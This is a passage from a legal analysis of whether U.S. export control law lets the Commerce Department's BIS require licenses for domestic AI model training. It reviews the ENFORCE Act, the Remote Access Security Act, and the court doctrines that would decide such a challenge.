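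The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, argued in *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) that the legal doubt arose because a neural network's abilities lie in its weights, a huge list of numbers that does not resemble traditional software. It said the bill imposed no controls and only clarified that BIS's authority extends to those weights. It added that the most advanced models would soon cost billions of dollars to produce but almost nothing to move across a border.

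That is a good reason to control exports of weights, but it does not explain why BIS would need power over development. The foundation described the bill as covering exports to "foreign entities of concern", but the introduced text does not contain that limit. The foundation also did not discuss the provision on U.S. persons.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members, opposed the bill in a letter to the committee, *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024). It argued that licensing would delay American models and give foreign competitors an opportunity. It also said licensing was unsuited to AI systems, which it described as "constantly learning and adapting". Most models' weights in fact stay fixed until the developer changes them, though developers change them often. The objection is stronger against a license for development, which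 might have required BIS to approve each round of fine-tuning.

SIIA also objected that there was no agreed way to measure the risks in the bill's definition. This objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because leading developers now rate their own models for biological and cyber risk, although each company still uses its own scale. SIIA wanted Congress to wait for the reporting process that President Biden had created for powerful models in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

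### The committee vote and the bill's end

The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on May 22, 2024. By then it had twelve sponsors, eight Republicans and four Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315*. The committee ordered the bill reported with amendments, but LegiScan lists only the introduced text, so the license clause and the definition may have changed before the vote. McCaul told the committee that the bill would allow controls on closed systems without affecting open-source models, but the introduced text has no exemption for open models. He may have been describing an amendment or how he expected BIS to use its discretion.

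Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defense authorization act by filing it as an amendment, according to Akin's *House Armed Services Approves FY25 NDAA with AI Provisions*. The House Rules Committee, which decides what amendments the House may consider, cut more than 1,300 proposals to 350, according to the news site MeriTalk. It is unclear whether the ENFORCE Act was among the 350. The earlier committee vote was the last action on the bill itself, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct in its entry *ENFORCE Act* (2024).

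### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, another proposal to amend the same Act, has advanced further in Congress. The House passed a version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025 as H.R. 2683, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

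Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS does not consider providing cloud computing to be an export, and that the bill addresses this gap. The bill would add remote access "by a foreign person" to the things the president must control under section 4812(a). It defines such access as using a network to access an item from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

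If the bill became law, BIS could require a license before an American cloud company rented chips in Virginia to a Chinese customer. The Act's power to inform exporters would also cover remote access, which would give Commerce a firmer basis for a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. BIS would still have to decide which items and users to cover, and it would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

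The bill would not cover a training run that involved only U.S. citizens and permanent residents, but its definition does not require the foreign person to be abroad. A French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco who logs in to her employer's chips in Texas is a foreign person using an item from another location. BIS could write a rule requiring a license for her access, which would burden domestic training much as the deemed-export rule does.

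The sponsors do not appear to have intended this. In the floor debate (*Remote Access Security Act*, Congressional Record, 2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner said the bill defined remote access as access by persons from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, although the text the House passed has no list of countries. He was discussing foreign users of American technology when he gave the example of training AI models to enable "systems that evade human oversight", a concern that also appeared in the ENFORCE Act.

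The table compares the two bills with the present U.S.-persons control.

| Activity in the United States | Present U.S.-persons control | ENFORCE Act as introduced | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company with only U.S. citizens on its staff trains a covered AI system for itself | License only if the work has a link to a listed end use or end user | BIS might have been able to require a license | No license |
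| A foreign engineer in California works on that training run over a network | Same rule | BIS might have been able to require a license | BIS could require a license if it found a serious risk |
| A cloud company in Virginia rents chips to a Chinese company for ordinary drug research | Same rule | No license unless the work supports a covered AI system | BIS could require a license if it found a serious risk |

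Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. The House bill is before the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page *Remote Access Security Act*. BIS has dealt with part of the problem through its November 2026 rule on chips in overseas data centers. It will take comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

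### Other export control bills

No export control bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to revive the ENFORCE Act's language on U.S. persons. The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced in the House in December 2025, would amend the Export Control Reform Act to require individual licenses for certain exports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence oversight of verified exports and restrictions on weaponizable advanced technology*. Senators introduced a bill of the same name in April 2026, and it went to the Banking Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

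The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 is milder. Its sponsors, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, want to let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Moolenaar was also one of the ENFORCE Act's original sponsors.

### Does a proposed power show that the power was missing?

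A developer challenging a license requirement for domestic training could argue that nobody would have proposed the ENFORCE Act if BIS already had the power to impose one. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill*, the sponsors described the bill as "giving" BIS authority over AI, which supports this argument. The sentence the bill would have added to section 4812 also began with "In addition", suggesting that the power would be new.

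Courts usually give such arguments little weight. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court said that congressional inaction supports several equally reasonable inferences, including that existing law already does what the proposal would have done. A bill can also fail because time runs out or because members dislike an unrelated provision. Congress never rejected the ENFORCE Act; one committee approved it overwhelmingly, and the full House did not vote on it. That committee's views in 2024 are also weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

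Supporters of a broad BIS power could also argue, as the Foundation for American Innovation did, that the bill would only have clarified the law. For exports, BIS's later conduct supports that argument. In January 2025 it imposed controls on closed model weights without a new statute, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. The controls show that BIS did not think it needed the bill, but BIS never enforced them, so they do not prove that a court would have agreed.

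The argument that McCaul's bill would only clarify existing law is much weaker for training than for exports. The Act's power over exports covers items in general, so it can include model weights even though Congress did not mention them. Its power over U.S. persons' activities covers six listed categories, and adding a seventh would change the law. This follows from the 2018 text and does not depend on McCaul's bill.

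The remote access bill is somewhat better evidence of a gap, because the House has passed it twice and BIS's opinions on cloud computing also suggest one. But its supporters described the gap differently. According to Latham & Watkins, McCormick said that BIS "has no authority" to require a license when someone trains a model by remotely accessing advanced chips. Representative Gabe Amo told the House only that the law did not "explicitly cover" remote access, and he credited President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule with steps to prevent it.

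A court would learn more from the December 2022 amendment that widened the list's last category, because Congress actually enacted it.

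## How a court would judge a domestic training control

Suppose BIS sends an American company an is-informed letter requiring a license to train its next model, which the company plans to keep in-house. On the better reading of the Act, BIS lacks this power. But a judge could agree that BIS had misread the Act and still decline to block the requirement, because Congress sharply limited what courts may review. Even a judge willing to block it might rule too late for a training run that should have taken a few months.

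### Whether a court may review the letter

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code (2024) exempts nearly everything Commerce does under ECRA from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. The 1979 export statute contained almost the same exemption. According to the National Academies, no other major export control statute of that period exempted Commerce from APA review.

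The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) routinely uses the exemption. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cited section 4821 as the reason for changing a rule that November without asking for comments. BIS could issue a general rule on AI training in the same way. The president would have to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR, but that requirement would not apply to a letter to one company, because the letter would not amend the EAR.

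The exemption leaves one narrow claim based on the statute, that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. The leading case is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). Congress had told the National Labor Relations Board that it "shall not" combine professional and other employees in one bargaining unit unless most of the professionals voted for it. The board combined them without a vote, and the Supreme Court allowed a judge to undo its decision.

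The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, applied this doctrine to export controls twice in July 2022. The D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022) concerned penalties for carriers that unknowingly help others violate the EAR. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), decided eleven days later, concerned a Chinese company on the Entity List. Both challengers lost. A challenger must show three things:

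- Congress has not expressly barred all judicial review.
- The challenger has no other procedure for getting its claim reviewed.
- The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

Commerce did not contest the first two conditions in the FedEx appeal, so the outcome depended on the last one. An ordinary mistake in reading a statute does not meet that condition. Both opinions compare an ultra vires claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

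### Why Changji Esquel lost

Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, where the U.S. government has found that China imprisons Uyghurs and subjects them to forced labor. Commerce put the company on the Entity List in July 2020 for using forced labor, which the company denied doing. Changji sued in 2021 and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the listing while the case continued.

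Changji made a respectable argument that Commerce could not list a company for abusing workers. Congress told Commerce to list foreign persons who threaten national security and foreign policy "pursuant to" one subparagraph of the Act's statement of policy. That subparagraph mentions weapons, terrorism, military programs and critical infrastructure, while human rights appear only in a later subparagraph.

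The D.C. Circuit relied on the necessary-action clause, section 4813(a)(16). It reasoned that listing human rights abusers helps carry out the Act, because protecting human rights is one of the Act's stated purposes, and that no other law prohibits such listings. Changji argued that by naming some reasons for listing, Congress had excluded others. The court called this kind of inference "a feeble helper in an administrative setting" and considered it even weaker under ultra vires review. It also gave Commerce extra deference because the case involved foreign affairs and national security. Changji cited a pending bill that would have added human rights to the subparagraph, but the court held that an unenacted bill cannot create a clear and mandatory command.

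Changji also argued that Commerce had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing. The court doubted that violating a regulation can ever be ultra vires, and it refused to examine the evidence.

### What the laboratory would have to show

The laboratory's main argument would have the same form as Changji's: Congress listed six categories of activity, and training an AI model is not among them. BIS could reply that one of the Act's purposes is to keep technology out of weapons programs, and that no provision forbids Commerce to require licenses for domestic research. On an ordinary reading, the necessary-action clause is a weak basis for adding a seventh category, but after *Changji Esquel*, BIS would have a much better chance of defending that addition in the federal courts in Washington.

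The laboratory could try to distinguish the case. Commerce clearly has power over exports to a Chinese textile company, and the dispute was about which reasons it could give for using it. A letter about domestic training would extend that power to a new kind of conduct. In the FedEx case, the D.C. Circuit described the Act as regulating "the movement across the United States' borders of items", which also helps the laboratory. But the court was not deciding how far the Act extends, and it also quoted the separate power over U.S. persons "wherever located".

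The closest thing to a prohibition in the Act is the last paragraph of its statement of policy, which lets the government use its authority "only in furtherance of" the listed objectives. That limit is mandatory, but the objectives are so broad that BIS could almost always cite one to justify a control.

The laboratory might also be unable to use one of its better arguments, that BIS's definition of support is a poor fit for a company that trains a model for itself. That argument concerns BIS's regulation, and *Changji Esquel* suggests that a court would not hear it. A court would also be unlikely to decide whether the model could help someone make a virus.

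The outcome would therefore depend largely on the reasons BIS gave. If it cited biological weapons and the company's own safety tests, a judge might think its reading of the statute wrong but not plainly wrong. If it cited only the risk of hacking, which is not on the list, the company would have a better claim. In their survey of existing powers over AI, Bullock and colleagues declined to estimate how often legal challenges would succeed because success would depend too heavily on such details.

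The Supreme Court (2025) has since endorsed the narrow test. In *NRC v. Texas*, the challengers argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no power to license a private site for storing spent fuel away from a reactor. The Court replied that they "basically dress up a typical statutory-authority argument as an ultra vires claim". A laboratory arguing that training is not on the list could get the same answer. Its position would be somewhat better, because the challengers in Texas had another way to get judicial review and the laboratory would have no obvious one. Suing in California would avoid the D.C. Circuit's precedents but not the Supreme Court's.

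### Reading the Act without deference

For 40 years, under the 1984 case *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The case challenged a rule that made herring fishermen pay up to $710 a day for observers on their boats. Congress had expressly provided for such payments in some other fisheries but had not mentioned Atlantic herring. Judges must now decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its authority, and they may not defer just because a statute is ambiguous, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of the holding.

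*Loper Bright* does not replace the ultra vires test, though it seems to help the laboratory, which, like the challengers in that case, would be objecting to a power that Congress had granted only for other activities. The ruling rests on the APA, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law", as the Cato Institute explains. Section 4821 makes that requirement inapplicable to ECRA.

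The laboratory could argue that the D.C. Circuit should reconsider its two export cases, because the court decided them while *Chevron* was still law and said that ultra vires review was even more deferential than *Chevron*. It could add that the Supreme Court in *Loper Bright* traced the judge's duty of independent judgment to the Constitution and to cases much older than the APA. The argument is fair, but the Supreme Court showed no sign of relaxing the ultra vires test when it decided *NRC v. Texas* a year after *Loper Bright*.

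*Loper Bright* would matter more if the question reached a judge in another way, such as a criminal prosecution, because the judge would then interpret the Act independently. She could still consider BIS's opinion, but under the older cases that the Supreme Court described, its weight would depend on how thorough, consistent and long-standing it was. BIS would do badly on this test, because it has apparently never treated ordinary domestic training as support for a weapon.

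A court would probably give more respect to BIS's view of the facts, such as what foreign weapons programs want. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, predicts that courts will generally keep upholding BIS's broad judgments about national security. But Moloney is writing about the Entity List, where the disputed term is "national security." The phrase "chemical or biological weapons" is much more definite, so a court would have less reason to let BIS decide what it covers.

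### A chemical weapons law and a burned thumb

A judge who interpreted the Act independently would also have a useful precedent in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had gotten her best friend pregnant. She stole an arsenic-based chemical from her employer, bought another chemical online, and spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend usually noticed the chemicals and avoided them. Her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

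Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty. The statute forbids anyone to use a chemical weapon and defines toxic chemicals so broadly that, as the Court observed, a parent could break the law by planning to poison the children's goldfish with vinegar. Bond received a six-year prison sentence.

All nine justices voted to reverse the judgment against Bond. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that the statute did not cover her crime. People would not ordinarily call what she did chemical warfare. States also normally punish local assaults, so the Court wanted a clear sign that Congress meant to make this one a federal crime. The other three justices thought that the statute plainly covered her crime but that the Constitution did not allow Congress to punish her under it.

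The laboratory's case resembles Bond's in some ways. Congress wrote both statutes mainly to address international dangers, and in both cases the government relies on broad wording to cover conduct entirely inside the United States. An ordinary speaker would not say that Bond used a chemical weapon when she put an irritant on a doorknob, or that a company training a coding assistant was helping to develop biological weapons.

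*Bond* is far from an exact match, however. Roberts relied heavily on the division of power between the federal government and the states, and training a frontier model is not a local crime that states have traditionally handled. He also distinguished Bond's conduct from terrorist plots and from the possession of substances that could harm many people. A model that greatly speeds up the production of a deadly virus is closer to those examples than to Bond's conduct, which burned one person's thumb. *Bond* therefore helps the developer of a general-purpose model more than the developer of a virology model with dangerous test results.

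Bond did not have to meet the ultra vires test, because she raised her argument as a criminal defendant. But the Supreme Court ruled in her favor about seven years after her arrest.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise a power of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court has used this kind of reasoning to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans.

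The Supreme Court justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under an emergency statute that lets presidents "regulate" importation, and six justices held that the statute does not authorize tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the doctrine, so that part of the opinion lacked a majority. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the Court as split into three camps. The last column of the table is an inference from the justices' reasoning.

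| Justices | View of the doctrine in the tariff case | Possible approach to domestic training |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | It applied, and neither the emergency nor the effect on foreign affairs created an exception | Require clear authorization, unless they treat security controls differently from tariffs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | The Court did not need it, because ordinary interpretation gave the answer | Rely on the Act's list of six categories |
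| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | It does not apply to foreign affairs statutes, and Congress had authorized the tariffs anyway | Read the Act without the doctrine if they see the letter as a foreign affairs measure |

Roberts gave several reasons for doubting that Congress had delegated the power to impose tariffs. No president had used the statute for tariffs in its half century. When Congress delegated power over tariffs, it said so explicitly and usually limited their size or duration. The government claimed that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion.

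Most of this reasoning would help the laboratory. A license requirement for domestic training would be new, and Congress listed the activities it wanted controlled. The economic stakes are harder to judge. BIS could point out that it had written to only one company about one model. The laboratory would answer that the court should consider the power BIS was claiming, which would cover any research that might help someone build a weapon.

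BIS would argue that the doctrine has little force in national security cases, a position Kavanaugh defended most fully in his dissent. The doctrine partly reflects limits on how much power Congress may give away, and courts have long applied those limits more loosely to foreign affairs. It also reflects a practical view of what Congress probably meant, and Congress usually wants presidents to have flexibility in dealing with foreign threats.

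Roberts answered that a foreign affairs exception made little sense for tariffs because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them. But he accepted that Congress may intend to give presidents substantial flexibility in many security matters, which leaves room for BIS to argue that export controls are different.

Even so, domestic training would be a poor case for an exception. Kavanaugh stressed that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America, and the older cases he quoted distinguish external affairs from internal ones. When a Texas company trains a model for its own programmers, the training is an internal matter unless BIS can connect the model to a foreign threat. If BIS had evidence that a foreign weapons program was about to steal the weights, the argument for an exception would be much stronger.

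The major questions doctrine is also hard to use in ultra vires review. The doctrine requires the government to show that Congress clearly authorized a power, but a challenger claiming ultra vires action must show that Congress clearly prohibited it. The importers in the tariff case did not face this problem because they could bring an ordinary suit in the Court of International Trade. In *Changji Esquel*, the D.C. Circuit said that rules of interpretation can settle close cases but did not establish a clear prohibition there. A judge might therefore accept the laboratory's major questions argument and still rule for BIS.

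### Whether training is speech

Constitutional claims are easier to bring before a judge. Section 4821 does not mention them, and courts usually require very clear language before concluding that Congress has barred them. The trial court ruled on FedEx's constitutional claim, for example, though FedEx lost. A laboratory would therefore have good reason to add a First Amendment claim even if it thought its argument about the Act was stronger.

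The best-known precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a license, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the license requirement was a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens.

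The full Ninth Circuit withdrew this well-known opinion to rehear the case, which weakens its value as precedent. The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, and the rehearing never took place. That year, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the rules were valid. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), by contrast, a trial judge upheld a license requirement for a disk of encryption code, even though the government let anyone export a book containing the same code.

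A training run is harder to describe as speech than Bernstein's program was. The engineers' source code expresses ideas to other engineers, and choosing the training data involves some judgment about content. But during most of the run, chips adjust billions of numbers that nobody will read. The *Bernstein* panel emphasized that it was not holding that all software is expressive.

BIS would therefore argue that it was regulating conduct. The government may restrict conduct that includes some expression if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more expression than necessary. Preventing biological weapons is important. The laboratory would reply that BIS was worried about what the model might tell people, which is a concern about content. This reply would be stronger if the model were a chatbot that could explain how to grow a virus than if it controlled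 laboratory equipment.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving services to foreign terrorist groups, even when the service was teaching them peaceful ways to resolve disputes. But the Court read the ban as covering only work done in coordination with the groups or under their direction, and said that people remained free to speak independently. The case would therefore help BIS defend a license requirement for training a model for a foreign weapons program, but would help the laboratory if the model had no foreign recipient.

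BIS could also argue that a control on activities avoids the main problem in *Bernstein*. Its letter would leave the laboratory's researchers free to publish their papers and source code. The laboratory plans to keep the model private, so BIS would not be stopping it from publishing anything. The absence of a recipient, the laboratory's best fact under the Act, would therefore weaken its First Amendment case.

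A developer planning an open release would have a much stronger First Amendment claim, because it cannot publish a model that the government won't let it create. Requiring that developer to get a license to train would be much like requiring a newspaper to get a license to buy ink. As the Harvard Law Review notes, the EAR's exception for published software reflects First Amendment values.

If a court did treat the letter as a prior restraint, section 4821, which protects BIS from ordinary claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, would help the laboratory show that the licensing system lacked the safeguards required for restrictions on speech. The *Bernstein* panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that they faced no firm deadline in some cases, and that applicants could not get judicial review of a denial. Rozenshtein called the June 2026 letter to Anthropic "standardless",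 and a laboratory could say the same of a letter that did not explain how to qualify for a license.

### Fair notice and a fair hearing

The laboratory could also argue that the words "could involve" support are too vague. That objection would be reasonable if BIS prosecuted a company that had never received a letter, but it is weaker once BIS has told the company exactly what to stop.

A claim that BIS had acted unfairly might do somewhat better. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to answer it, even though Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself. A laboratory with billions of dollars invested in a training run could ask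 for the same. Winning would get it a better explanation and a chance to reply, but not necessarily permission to train.

Courts are less sympathetic to general complaints that export rules are harsh. FedEx argued that it was unconstitutional to penalize carriers that did not know they were helping someone break the law. According to the D.C. Circuit, the trial court found the policy rational, and FedEx did not appeal that part of the ruling. Commerce may therefore impose civil penalties for unknowingly aiding a violation. If the laboratory ignored the letter, its cloud supplier could be liable even if nobody had told the supplier about the letter.

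### How long a weak reading could last

A laboratory has several ways to get a legal ruling, but those that give a judge the most freedom to interpret the Act are the riskiest for the laboratory.

| What the laboratory does | What a judge would decide | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sues immediately under the Act | Whether BIS violated a clear and mandatory limit | An ordinary misreading is not enough |
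| Sues immediately under the Constitution | Whether the letter restricts speech or denies fair procedure | Training may not be speech, and fair procedure may mean only a chance to reply |
| Keeps training and contests a civil penalty | Possibly what the Act means | It risks a large penalty, and its suppliers may refuse to help |
| Keeps training and faces prosecution | What the Act means, without deferring to BIS | Its executives risk prison |

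The third row includes the word "possibly" because it is unclear whether section 4821's exception for civil penalties restores ordinary judicial review. The exception clearly gives the company a formal hearing within Commerce first. As for review afterward, the D.C. Circuit did apply APA standards in a 1993 penalty case under the old statute.

Most laboratories would sue immediately rather than defy the letter. They would ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days, or a preliminary injunction. A laboratory would have good evidence of harm, since its chips would sit idle while competitors trained models, and it probably could not recover the lost money from the government. But it must also show that it is likely to win, or at least that it has raised a serious legal question. The D.C. Circuit denied Changji an injunction because its legal claim was too weak,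 regardless of any harm to the company.

Past cases have taken much longer than a training run. Changji lost its appeal almost exactly two years after Commerce listed it, and more than eight months after the trial court denied the injunction. The tariff case moved unusually fast and had enormous sums at stake, but the Supreme Court's decision still came about a year after the first tariffs. Trial judges had ruled against the tariffs much earlier, in 2025, but they did not apply the ultra vires test.

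A court might block a BIS letter within a few weeks if it named no listed weapon or foreign service. If the letter instead cited biological weapons and relied on the company's own test results, it could probably stay in force for several months, even if BIS had misread the Act. By then the company might have missed its reserved time on the chips or changed the model to satisfy BIS.

The company might also negotiate instead of suing, as Anthropic did in June 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). A customer sued in that case, but a model that a company trains for itself has no customers who could sue. Outsiders might never learn of the restriction because, as Just Security notes, the government does not publish is-informed letters.

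BIS could also withdraw its letter once a judge seemed likely to rule against the agency. The laboratory could argue that the judge should decide the case anyway because BIS might send another letter, but the laboratory would have little reason to keep paying lawyers once it could train its model. BIS could then use the same reading of the Act against another company.
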